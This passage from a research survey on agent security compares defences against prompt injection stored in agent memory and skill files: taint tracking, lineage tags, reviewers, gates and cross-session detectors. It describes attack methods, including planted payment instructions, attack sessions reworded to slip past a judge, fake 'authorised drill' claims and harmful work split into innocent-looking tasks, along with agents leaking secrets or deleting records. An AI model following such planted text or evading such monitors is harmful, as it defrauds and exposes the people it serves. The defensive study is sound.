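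The overall comparison is less informative because FIDES performed poorly on this benchmark. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, well above FIDES. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to block risky actions based on labels, so it warns whenever untrusted data could have reached an action, and TaintBench counts many of those warnings as errors. FIDES also gave no warnings in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how the researchers connected it to those frameworks.

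Cai and colleagues also designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint is built to detect, and several of its scenario groups correspond directly to NeuroTaint's stages. They fixed the labels before comparing the detectors, which helps, but no outside group checked the labels. On two benchmarks built by other researchers, NeuroTaint and FIDES performed almost identically. Those benchmarks test whether an action is unsafe, not where it came from, so the results are not evidence for or against NeuroTaint's advantage.

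NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios where an action only shared a topic with an untrusted source. That could be a serious problem in a purchasing department, where outside documents and legitimate payments constantly mention the same suppliers and products. Label creep could return, this time because of mistaken similarity rather than an overly cautious rule.

NeuroTaint also examines the record after the agent has finished, taking an average of 0.25 seconds per run. It could show the company that the vendor's document led to the payment, but by then the money would have left the account.

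### What an agent learns from a refusal

A defence can create an implicit flow when it blocks an action. Suppose an agent tries to open a confidential file about a planned merger and the defence blocks it with the message "permission denied". The refusal reveals that the file exists, since a missing file would have produced a different message. If the agent then mentions a planned merger in an email to an outsider, it leaks the information even though no labelled text reached the agent.

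*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) defines this leak by four conditions: the software refuses an action, the agent later does something with an outside effect, no returned data connects the two, and the later action would have been different without the refusal. Ordinary taint tracking misses the leak because a refused call produces no output to label.

Denning noticed a similar leak in 1976. A program that could read a secret number could deliberately commit that many security violations, and its owner could then learn the number from the log of aborted operations. One remedy was to leave such violations out of the log, but that made programs harder to debug. An agent's refusal log creates the same dilemma, especially if a later session can read it.

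Chinaei's system, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), adds each refused action to its record of where data came from and links it to the next tool call. ARM blocks any call that it can trace back to a refusal through such a link. It can't detect whether the refusal influenced the agent, so it assumes that it did.

Chinaei accepts that this will block some harmless calls, but it could block more than it first appears. Applied literally, the rule would count each blocked call as a new refusal, link the next call to it and block that one too, leaving the agent unable to do anything else in the session. A company would need an exception, perhaps for calls that send nothing outside. It could also give the same reply for missing and forbidden files, so that a refusal reveals less.

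The evidence for ARM is three constructed attacks, one of which used a refusal. ARM blocked all three, and a simpler version that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. Chinaei designed each attack so that a feature missing from the simpler version would determine whether it was blocked. The tests therefore show that the mechanism works as intended, but they don't measure how often agents leak information this way or how much ordinary work ARM would interrupt.

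ARM's record also covers only one session. If the agent is refused access to a merger file, it may write in its memory that the file exists but is locked. When it reads that note in the next session, ARM's record won't include the refusal from which the agent learned about the file.

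## Acting on the label: warn, review or block

Suppose the clerk's note about the bank account reaches session 2 with a correct external label. The payment will still go through unless something uses that label. The company can show the label to the model as a warning, or give it to a separate reviewer that checks the payment. The company can also use a gate, which is code outside the model that allows, blocks, changes or escalates a tool call before it runs. In published tests, warnings did little once an agent had saved harmful content, but reviews prevented most of the harm. Gates can be stricter than either, but they can stop a lot of ordinary work.

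### Showing the label to the model

Xu and colleagues tested three defences that only add text to what the model reads. The first put general principles in the agent's standing instructions, telling it to treat stored state with caution. The second told the agent at the start of each session that it could inspect and edit its memory and task files and challenge suspicious entries. The third wrapped both files in markers that identified their contents as untrusted.

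The table covers the caution principles and the untrusted markers. Each cell gives the number of saved instructions that later caused harm, out of the total saved. Each model faced 30 scheduled-task attacks and 36 memory attacks.

| Model and channel | No defence | Caution principles | Untrusted markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, scheduled | 25 of 28 | 25 of 29 | 18 of 20 |
| Qwen3-235B, memory | 19 of 24 | 26 of 30 | 14 of 17 |
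| GLM-5, scheduled | 12 of 12 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |
| GLM-5, memory | 4 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, scheduled | 3 of 3 | None saved | 1 of 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, memory | 8 of 8 | None saved | 1 of 1 |

With the untrusted markers, every model saved fewer harmful instructions, but the markers rarely changed what an agent did with an instruction once it was saved. The share of saved instructions that caused harm fell in only one of the six rows, GLM-5's scheduled tasks, and a rerun on the same day without the markers produced a similar drop. The two Claude rows add little evidence because each depends on a single saved instruction.

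With the caution principles, GLM-5 and Claude saved almost no harmful instructions, but Claude's score on the user's own tasks fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. More memory attacks succeeded against Qwen3-235B with the principles than without them. The agents had permission to edit the files, but none corrected or deleted an existing entry in any of the five later sessions.

These markers are a weak version of a lineage tag because every stored entry got the same one, which made a user's real preference look as untrusted as a stranger's instruction. The warning also conflicted with Nanobot's standing instruction to apply saved preferences. A tag that names the source gives the model more information, but in Zhan and colleagues' test, keeping the source in a memory's wording helped only modestly.

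### Reviewing the action before it runs

Liao and colleagues built SkillRelayGuard, which combines a specific warning with a review of the agent's next action. It works in six steps:

1. During a session, the software records the user's task, the skill files the agent reads, its tool calls and the changes to its workspace.
2. After the session, a separate model (GPT-5.4) proposes links between skills and artifacts. For each link it has to cite a requirement in the skill, the tool call that carried it out and the resulting content in the artifact.
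3. Ordinary code checks that the cited evidence exists and belongs to the right skill and artifact. It stores the accepted links and a hash of the artifact where the agent can't write.
4. When a later session reads that version of the artifact, the software shows the model which task and skills produced it, with the evidence. It also reminds the model that requests inside the artifact don't extend what the user authorised.
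5. Before the agent submits anything through a monitored interface, GPT-5.4 reviews the exact request in a separate call. It checks whether the current task authorises the action, whether the data suits the recipient, and whether the original records support the important claims. A statement in the artifact that something is "approved" doesn't count as authorisation.
6. The agent gets the advice and can revise, abandon or confirm the request. A revised request needs another review, but the agent may confirm a request even if the reviewer advised holding it.

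The warning in step 4 reaches the model only after the call that read the file has finished. If a single script reads a file and sends it somewhere, the warning comes too late, which is one reason for the separate review.

In one test, an agent drafted release notes repeating a planted claim that no validation problems remained. The reviewer advised holding the notes. The agent then reread the original records and listed the unresolved problem as pending.

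Liao and colleagues ran one model in each of three agent programs on all 270 attack cases in SkillRelayBench:

| Agent | Harm without the guard | Harm with the guard | Both user tasks completed without it | Both completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.4% | 17.4% | 85.6% | 90.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 75.9% | 13.7% | 75.9% | 88.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.2% | 1.5% | 77.4% | 83.7% |
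| All runs | 69.5% | 10.9% | 79.6% | 87.5% |

Security measures usually make agents complete fewer tasks, so the increase is surprising. Liao and colleagues suggest that planted content often damages the user's work too, so correcting it helps both security and the task. But every case contained an attack, so we can't tell from these results how often the review would interrupt clean work.

On average, the guard used 27,300 tokens and 91.5 seconds per case, or 4.3% of all tokens and 40.2% of the running time. A minute and a half hardly matters for an overnight report, but a clerk waiting for an agent to send an email would notice it.

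A further test with GPT-5.3-Codex separated the warning from the review:

| Configuration | Harm occurred | Harm through the intended chain | Both user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.4% | 61.1% | 85.6% |
| Warning only | 73.3% | 58.5% | 93.3% |
| Review only | 25.9% | 24.8% | 95.2% |
| Warning and review | 17.4% | 17.0% | 90.4% |

The warning alone had little effect on harm, even though it named the skills behind each artifact and gave evidence. This is a better test of a lineage tag than the uniform markers in CarryoverBench, and the results are consistent.

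Provenance may still be important. In the review-only configuration, the reviewer had the provenance records, and the software used them to select original materials for it to check. The comparison shows that a record is more useful to a reviewer than to the agent doing the work. But Liao and colleagues didn't test a reviewer without the records, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from them.

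Some of the remaining harm is possible because the agent can ignore the advice. The attacks weren't designed to get past SkillRelayGuard, but a real attacker could write content aimed at the reviewer, which is itself a language model. GPT-5.4 was both the reviewer and the judge of whether harm occurred, so it could miss the same problems in both roles.

### MemLineage's gate

Ouyang and Hou's memory system, MemLineage, uses a gate to make the final decision on sensitive actions instead of leaving it to the agent. When the software retrieves a memory entry, it checks the signature, looks up the trust label and places the entry between markers that include the label. If the agent then requests a sensitive action, the gate reads the labels from those markers and ignores the model's account of its sources.

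The gate first finds the memory entries that the call's arguments mention and takes the worst label among them. It then applies a rule to each important argument. For example, the recipient of a bank transfer may come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user, but not from an outsider's to-do list. The gate returns one of five verdicts:

- **Allow:** none of the relevant entries is external or derived from untrusted sources, so the call runs.
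- **Deny:** the gate refuses the call and tells the agent that untrusted content is involved.
- **Require user:** the agent waits for a person to decide.
- **Strip and retry:** the software removes the untrusted entries from the prompt and asks the agent to try again.
- **Repair and retry:** the software replaces only the unauthorised argument with a value from a trusted source, records both sources and retries the call.

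The company decides in advance which response to use when the gate finds a problem.

Ouyang and Hou also tested the gate with live models on their two-session version of the vendor case. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-mini sometimes tried to send the email, but with MemLineage no email went out in 20 trials with the first model or 10 with the second. These samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals allow failure rates of up to 16% and 28%, respectively.

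The responses differed more in how well the agent recovered. Ouyang and Hou tested them on six combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo. They deliberately set up the agent to trust instructions in tool results, so that the attacks would succeed without a defence:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Calls blocked | Calls repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
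| No defence | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Strip and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 | 0 |
| Repair and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 | 4 |

Strip and retry needed 31 blocks because the model kept returning to the same payment workflow. Repair was more efficient, but it requires a trusted replacement value. In these tests, the benchmark's correct answers supplied the bill details. A company would need an equivalent source, such as invoice records directly from its bank.

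### One rule for the call or one for each argument

In Ouyang and Hou's 13 scripted tasks, separate rules for each argument let nine legitimate actions through, while a single rule for the whole context let through none. In their bank transfer examples, when a trusted bill supplied both the recipient and the amount, the argument rules allowed the transfer, but the whole-context rule refused it because an outsider's note was also in the context. When the outsider's text had changed the recipient, or both values, the argument rules restored them from the bill. Both approaches refused the transfer when the outsider's text was the only evidence.

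*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that no rule that applies to a whole tool call can solve this problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The web page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. In an attack, text on the page also changes the recipient. Both calls contain untrusted text, so a rule that checks only whether any argument is untrusted will either block the legitimate email or allow the attack.

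The PACT system gives each tool argument a role. Targets (such as recipients), commands and credentials must come from trusted sources, while content may come from outside. Other roles cover arguments that select an object or change a tool's behaviour. PACT also tracks each value's sources and trust level. When it combines values, the result keeps all their sources and takes the lowest of their trust levels, in line with Denning's rule.

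Before a tool call, PACT checks that every argument is trusted enough for its role and has no forbidden source. It also checks that any required approval is in place. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call, unless the company has defined a trusted procedure that can certify that value for that role.

With correct sources and roles supplied by hand, PACT made no errors in 17 test scenarios. The real difficulty is getting that information automatically. On 20 real tools, PACT assigned the correct role to 87.1% of arguments and the correct provenance to 77.4%. Fan and colleagues then ran the automatic version on AgentDojo. These are the results for the three models they describe as the strongest:

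| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | PACT | Attacks stopped: no defence | CaMeL and PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% |

PACT kept more of the agents' usefulness than CaMeL, which separates planning from the processing of untrusted text. PACT's perfect security scores are limited evidence, because there were only 27 injection tasks and the undefended models already resisted 24 to 26 of them.

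PACT assumes that the roles are right and that no source goes missing along the way. It also doesn't cover harmful text in an argument that is allowed to contain outside content. For example, PACT can let the agent copy a false note that a software fault is fixed into the body of a help page.

PACT follows values from one tool call to the next, but its results don't depend on labels stored with files for later sessions. By default, it gives low trust to whatever a file-reading tool returns. If an account number the clerk had confirmed and one from a stranger were both read from a memory file, PACT therefore couldn't tell them apart and would probably block both.

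### PACE: checking the effect against the request

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, combine provenance with a second question: did the user authorise this effect? Before each tool call, PACE checks two things:

- It draws the possible paths from untrusted or secret data to the call. If a path leads to an unsafe effect, PACE looks for a way to cut it, either by blocking the call or by cutting off every affected argument.
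- It lists the call's effects, such as which file would change or who would receive the data, and compares them with permissions derived only from the user's request. Text written by the model or an outsider can't widen those permissions.

Li and colleagues prove guarantees for a strict version, PACE-C, in which the path check and the effect check must both hold for the final call. Their experiments used a more permissive version, PACE-P, which can let a call run when the path check blocks it but the effect check approves it. The proof that the path stays cut doesn't apply to such a call.

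Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons. On the full benchmarks, task performance fell by less than three percentage points. In a smaller test with attacks adapted to the defence, none of the 30 attacks succeeded, compared with 21 of 30 without the defence. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with the defence extends up to 11.4%.

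A separate test with Qwen-3.8-27B shows how differently the two checks affect ordinary work. The full version in the table also includes the step that can restore or repair blocked calls:

| Version | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
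| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check stopped the attacks, but only because it flagged most calls for blocking. On AgentDyn, another benchmark of attacks on agents, it proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. Most of the useful protection came from comparing each call's effect with the user's request. For a company, a record of origin is therefore a poor basis for blocking without a separate record of what the user authorised.

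In this test, the full version still halved task completion on AgentDyn, so the loss of under three points on the full benchmarks doesn't hold for every set of tasks. PACE also depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool can do. Li and colleagues prepared policies for each benchmark, and a company would have to write and maintain its own.

PACE doesn't carry its provenance graph from one run to the next. It treats memory records as untrusted by default, so it can still handle the clerk's note cautiously in session 2. It would need a stored lineage record from another system to trace the note to the document it came from.

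### SPA: keeping the label between requests

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses a case much like the vendor's. On Monday, an agent reads an invoice that lists an attacker's bank account, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. SPA stores each step's result with its integrity and confidentiality labels. When a later request uses the result, SPA restores the original labels along with the value.

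SPA also keeps stored content away from the model that plans the work. For each request, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. It receives only a description of each stored item, such as its data type and the request that produced it. Code then tracks the labels through the plan, including through decisions that depend on untrusted data, and rejects the whole plan if a tool would receive data it is not allowed to use. A separate model without tools can read untrusted text during execution, but its answer keeps the labels of that text.

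To test SPA's label checks, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests. The agent completed 62.5% of the tasks with the checks off. With them on, it completed 35.3%, and about 45% of trials ended because the checks rejected a plan. Many legitimate tasks need an outside value for a sensitive action, and SPA blocks the call if even one argument isn't trusted enough.

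In this test, the label checks reduced attack success only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because planning before reading untrusted text had already stopped nearly all the attacks. AgentDojo counted two of the remaining attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks barely test delayed harm from stored content.

SPA's labels last beyond a single request, and the design could keep them for later sessions. The experiment didn't test that, since all the requests in a sequence shared one session and its chat history. SPA also relies on the company to set the right policy for every tool. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost usefulness by setting separate requirements for each argument, which would bring SPA closer to PACT and MemLineage.

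### How much to block

The best argument for blocking is that the agent can't overrule a block. With SkillRelayGuard, 88 of 810 runs still caused harm. That rate may be acceptable for a draft report that someone will read before it goes out, but not for payments that nobody can reverse. If the labels and rules are correct, a gate also doesn't become more lenient when an outsider's text is persuasive.

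A gate can make the agent useless. Ouyang and Hou tested an extreme version that withheld all stored memory. It stopped all three scripted attacks but also failed all four harmless tasks. If a gate refuses nearly half of an office's requests, as SPA's checks did in the test, employees will probably ask for exceptions or switch it off. Sending every refusal to a person only partly solves this, because someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them.

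Blocking is easiest to justify for arguments that decide where money or data goes, or which command runs, because there are relatively few of them and a company can often name the sources that may supply them. Review is better suited to the content of reports and messages, where outside information is normal and the problem may be a false claim. SkillRelayBench suggests that companies need both, since false evidence had the highest chain success rate of the three mechanisms, and much of it would end up in content that a rule for blocking arguments allows.

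### The clerk's payment

In session 2, a warning would show the agent that the account number came from the vendor's document and that nobody at the company had confirmed it. A careful agent would ask the clerk before paying. The tests of warnings suggest that many agents would pay without asking.

A reviewer would compare the proposed payment with the clerk's request and the original document. It could find that the note left out a sentence limiting the account to one regional office, and advise the agent to hold the payment if the invoice comes from a different office. This works only if the company kept the document. If the document itself contained a fraudulent account number, the note would match it, so the reviewer would need independent evidence, such as the company's existing supplier records.

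A gate could require every payment account to come from an approved supplier record or a new confirmation by an employee. The clerk's note meets neither condition, so the gate would stop the payment and request confirmation from the clerk. For payments, this is safer than automatically switching to an approved account already in the accounting system, because the vendor may really have changed banks and the money would then go to the old account.

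The confirmation request should show where the account number came from. If the clerk sees only an amount, an account and an approval button, they have no more information than the agent had. The clerk should confirm the account by calling a number the company already has, not one from the document. The company can then record who confirmed it and mark that account as trusted for this vendor, so the next payment doesn't need the same check.

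If the agent's summary had lost its external label in session 1, a gate that relied on the label would allow the payment. A company can reduce this risk by making the gate treat any account number without a recorded source as unconfirmed.

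## When every piece is acceptable and the combination is not

A gate can stop the clerk's payment because an outsider supplied the account number, but some harmful actions have no suspicious source. Suppose employees have asked the purchasing agent to note three facts about a warehouse: its cleaning contract ends in March, its forklift leases end in March, and its deliveries go to another address from April. The company has marked each note as suitable for suppliers because each fact is something at least one supplier needs to know. Later an employee asks the agent to send the cleaning firm an update, and the agent puts all three facts in one email. The cleaning firm can now work out that the warehouse is closing, before the company has told the people who work there.

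### Why the combined label stays clean

Under Denning's lattice rule, the email takes the least upper bound of its sources' labels. Let *t* be the label all three notes share, meaning that the content is trusted and suppliers may read it. Combining identical labels only gives the same label back:

*t* ⊔ *t* ⊔ *t* = *t*

A hundred such notes would give the same result. Lists of permitted readers don't help either, because intersecting three identical lists gives the same list. The software kept every label and applied the rule correctly at every step, so this isn't laundering.

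The rule works only if a combination is no more dangerous than its most dangerous part. That condition also failed when an agent, asked to free up disk space, used an accurate list of old folders and deleted tax records. Both the list and the request came from employees.

### Aggregation in databases

Database researchers call the warehouse problem aggregation. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo define it as building a sensitive result from less sensitive inputs, typically from different sources. A related problem, inference, arises when someone can calculate a forbidden answer from permitted ones. Suppose one session saves the total pay of a five-person team, £210,000, and another saves the total without the manager, £148,000. Anyone with both files can work out that the manager earns £62,000.

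One response is to classify sets of data as well as single items. *Views for Multilevel Database Security* (Denning, Akl and colleagues, 1987) discusses doing this with views, which are definitions of arbitrary sets of stored or derived data. A company could then allow access to either pay total but restrict a view that contains both.

Another response is to keep each user's past queries and check what the next answer would add to what that user has already learned. The Waterloo notes describe this as resource-intensive, and it fails when users collude, because each user's history looks harmless on its own.

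### The Chinese Wall rule

In 1989, Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, gave a mathematical form to a rule from the financial industry. An analyst who has seen one company's confidential files must not see those of a competitor. The system groups files by company, groups competing companies into conflict classes, and records who has opened what. It grants a request in either of these cases:

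- The analyst has already opened files from the same company.
- The analyst has opened nothing from that company's conflict class.

A new analyst can open anything. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst can still open a bank's files but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the system would block Oil Company A's files instead. A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule. In Brewer and Nash's example, a manager who wants one analyst to cover for a sick colleague first has to know which files that analyst has already opened.

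The record of what an analyst has read has to follow the analyst across programs, because otherwise the analyst could open each competitor's files in a different program. An agent's sessions create the same loophole. If the record of what the agent has read restarts with each session, the agent can read one bidder's prices today and a competitor's tomorrow, and combine them through its memory file.

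Shared files can also let users get around the rule. Suppose one analyst is allowed to read about Oil Company A and a bank, while a colleague is allowed to read about Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's data into the bank's files, the colleague can learn about both oil companies without opening a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore let users write to a company's files only if they can't read any other company's confidential data.

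Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, points out that under that restriction, an analyst who has read two companies' files can no longer write anything. Sandhu applies the writing limits to each running program, so that one person can still work for both companies in separate programs. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, instead changes the writing rule and lets the set of conflicts change over time.

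### Labels that list their sources

Brewer and Nash thought that the standard lattice model of the time could not represent their rule. Sandhu showed that it can if a label lists the companies the information came from. Each position in the label stands for one conflict class, and a dash means that nothing came from that class. With banks in the first position and oil companies in the second:

[Bank A, –] ⊔ [–, Oil Company A] = [Bank A, Oil Company A]

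[Bank A, –] ⊔ [Bank B, –] = a top label that no user or program may hold

The warehouse email therefore got through because its labels, "Trusted, suppliers may read", didn't include what it was about. Combining labels can still be useful. If a label listed the email's three subjects, a rule could block sending them together, and a lineage record already contains the information needed for that label.

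Writing the rules is harder. Sandhu's conflict classes cover pairs of competitors, but a rule for the warehouse case may have to cover all three facts together. A company that sorts its data into 12 categories has 66 possible pairs and 220 possible triples to consider. It will probably list only the few combinations it has already thought of, and the facts that point to a warehouse closure may not be among them.

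### Judging an action's ancestors together

Lineage also makes a more general review possible. Before a sensitive action, the software could follow the derivation links back from the action to every item that contributed to it. These items are the action's ancestors. The review would then have three steps:

1. The software collects the ancestors, along with the task each one came from and its label.
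2. Ordinary code checks the whole set against the company's list of forbidden combinations.
3. A person or a separate model reads the set next to the user's request and the recipient's name, and judges what the pieces reveal or do together.

For the warehouse email, the reviewer would get three short notes instead of the hundreds in the agent's memory, and would have a reasonable chance of noticing that together they describe a closure.

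Tracking lineage can also be less restrictive than the Chinese Wall, which would stop a purchasing agent from comparing competing bids because it couldn't read more than one. With lineage, the company can let the agent read everything and block any message to one bidder that has another bidder's offer among its ancestors.

Reviewing one action at a time still misses combinations spread across several actions. If the agent sends the cleaning firm three emails on three different days, each email has only one ancestor. To catch the combination, the software would also have to collect the ancestors of everything it has already sent to that firm, which amounts to a Chinese Wall around the recipient. Even then, the cleaning firm and the forklift company could combine what they have each received.

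The fact that makes an action harmful may also have played no part in producing it. In the disk space case, the duty to keep tax records contributed to neither the list of folders nor the request to delete them. A reviewer who saw only those two items would probably approve the deletion. The reviewer also needs the rules for the affected files, and those rules may be in another department's system.

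SkillRelayGuard's reviewer already gets some of an artifact's history, but Liao and colleagues tested it on planted attacks, not on combinations of innocent notes.

### Violations that no single agent can see

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) comes closer to testing a joint review. Wu and Gong, who work at the software company Atlassian, study "context-fragmented violations", in which every action looks permissible given what the acting agent knows, but the sequence breaks a company rule. In their example, a research agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in "Titan". A marketing agent reads the log and mentions the fix in a customer email, unaware that Titan is a secret project.

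Distributed Sentinel attaches a signed token to each message between agents. The token points to the source record and lists the limits on that record's use. Before the marketing agent sends its email, the software queries the research department's system to check whether the record may leave the company. That system returns only yes or no.

The system also checks combinations of data. In the published code, it collects the data categories from every step in a chain and blocks an outgoing message if they include a listed pair, such as salaries and personal details. This is the check in step 2 above, with a very short list of pairs.

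Wu and Gong tested Distributed Sentinel on 200 scenarios, 160 of them violations and 40 legitimate. It caught 96% of the violations, compared with 74% for a GPT-5.4 judge that was given one action at a time and no information from other departments. The advantage was much smaller on the 20 aggregation cases, where it caught 19 and the judge caught 17. In another 20 cases, which involved inferring restricted information from harmless-looking signals, it caught 19 and the judge caught none, but its code has a rule for such cases. Since Wu and Gong wrote both the rules and the scenarios, these results don't show how well the system would handle a combination nobody had anticipated.

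False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. The reported precision of 0.93 implies that the system blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate scenarios, or 28%. Wu and Gong designed these scenarios to resemble violations, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. But participants in their user study estimated that the system would block under 2% of legitimate operations, and nothing in the benchmark supports a figure that low.

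They also ran eight models without the system, giving each agent only its own department's rules. The models committed between 13.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 97.5% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the possible violations, compared with 3.1% to 6.2% with the system on. The exact figures are uncertain because the breakdown by type of violation doesn't match the totals. For Claude Opus 4.6, the breakdown implies an overall rate of about 4%. The broader conclusion is more secure because an agent can't reliably follow a rule it hasn't been given.

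### CSTM-Bench

Another approach is to give a detector more sessions to read. Azarafrooz tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (April 2026) with a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. Azarafrooz works at Intrinsec AI, which publishes software similar in design to the method that did best.

The benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set contains 26 attacks spread over several sessions, 14 plain harmless scenarios and 14 harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request. Every scenario gives the agent a short policy that defines what counts as a violation.

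The first set mixes the attacks with ordinary sessions. To make the second set, Azarafrooz had Claude Opus 4.7 reword every attack session that a judge had flagged. The model kept details such as file paths and web addresses, and tried up to six times to get each session past the judge. Afterwards, in 12 of the 26 attacks, the judge flagged none of the sessions when it reviewed each one alone.

Azarafrooz compared three ways of giving the material to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first, the model judged each session separately. In the second, it read the full log of all the sessions at once. In the third, it read a memory of at most 50 messages, chosen because they differed most from examples of what the agent's policy allows.

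| What the model read | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, reworded set | False alarms, plain scenarios | False alarms, attack-like scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A 50-item memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The first two methods lost nearly half their recall on the reworded set, while the memory lost about a quarter. The full log did badly even though it never filled more than 15% of the model's context window. Azarafrooz argues that the harmless sessions obscured the evidence, so a larger window would not help.

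The memory's lead over the full log was small for attacks that only a cross-session view could catch. Of the 12 attacks in which no session was suspicious by itself, the memory caught six and the full log caught five. Most of its lead came from the other 14 attacks, which each had at least one suspicious session. It caught 13 of those and the full log caught eight, seemingly mainly because the memory kept the suspicious session from being overlooked.

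The limit of 50 items can't explain the result either. The attack scenarios contained only 22 to 40 messages each, so the memory never ran out of space. The improvement must have come from leaving out ordinary messages, from the order of the rest, or from the different instructions the model received with them. Azarafrooz lists the effect of the instructions as an open question.

The samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for recall on the reworded set are 54% to 86% for the memory and 32% to 68% for the full log. Azarafrooz describes all the numbers as directional, and notes that the data are synthetic and that the judge, the rewriter and the detectors all came from one company's model family. None of the methods had lineage records, so the benchmark provides evidence about reading more sessions but not about following the links between them.

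Attackers can also target a detector that reads many sessions. In some scenarios, the attacker uses a final session to claim that everything before it was an authorised security drill. If the detector withdraws its warning because of this claim, CSTM-Bench counts the attack as missed.

### Linking attacks across separate agents

An attacker can also spread an attack across agents that share no files or memory. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) at Tynapse consider an attacker who sends variants of one malicious instruction to a company's coding, support and data analysis agents. Each team sees a single incident. The researchers try to detect that the incidents are part of the same attack.

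Their method needs all the agents' traffic to pass through one gateway, which records prompts, tool calls and timing. It compares each pair of sessions by their sequence of tool calls, *k*(tools), and their writing style, *k*(style):

similarity = 0.6 × *k*(tools) + 0.4 × *k*(style)

The method gave timing a weight of zero because timing didn't help on the study's data. It reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning that a random pair of sessions from one campaign had an 82% chance of scoring higher than a random pair from different campaigns. Random guessing would get 0.5, and detectors designed for single sessions reached at most 0.52 when adapted to this task.

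That comparison puts the detectors at a somewhat unfair disadvantage, because the researchers linked sessions by how similar their danger scores were, and two unrelated attacks can be equally dangerous. An unweighted combination of tool use and prompt text did slightly better than the main method, scoring 0.825.

The method also relies partly on how attackers write. When the researchers compared sessions by one attacker in different styles with sessions by different attackers in the same style, the AUC fell to 0.60. Using tool calls alone gave 0.69 in that test. The data were synthetic. Park and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which sessions an analyst should review together, not to block anything automatically.

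### The 2025 espionage campaign

A real attack has used tasks that each looked acceptable on their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

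The attackers claimed to work for security firms and split the operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Their software tracked progress and combined the results from multiple sessions. Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. It then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them.

This case is good evidence that capable attackers divide up their work, but it doesn't test lineage tagging, because the attackers were the users and controlled the software that connected the sessions. A model provider can't attach reliable tags to files on an attacker's computer, so it has to look for patterns in the requests it receives.

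### How many of the alarms would be real

Harmful combinations are probably rare, which makes even a fairly accurate detector hard to use. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 sensitive actions a month, 20 of which are harmful combinations, and a reviewer catches 15 of them. The usefulness of its alarms depends almost entirely on how often it flags harmless actions:

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a month | Real alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
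|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 15 | 13% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 15 | 60% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, staff would have to check about 68 alarms for each real one. Existing tests are far too small to show that a detector can do better. CSTM-Bench's memory raised no false alarms in 14 plain scenarios, but the true rate could still be as high as 23%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a company would need to test about 30,000 harmless cases without an alarm.

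Lineage records could reduce the number of actions that need a joint review. Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 actions send something outside the company and draw on notes from more than one earlier session, and that all 20 harmful actions are among them. A reviewer that flags 1% of harmless actions would then raise about 20 false alarms while catching 15 of the harmful ones. This works only if the records are complete, because a harmful action with a missing link would never reach the reviewer.

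Comparing every pair of sessions makes the problem worse. With 10,000 sessions there are nearly 50 million pairs, so Park and colleagues suggest filtering the sessions first, then comparing only those from the same period that used similar tools.

### Privacy and the limits of what one company can see

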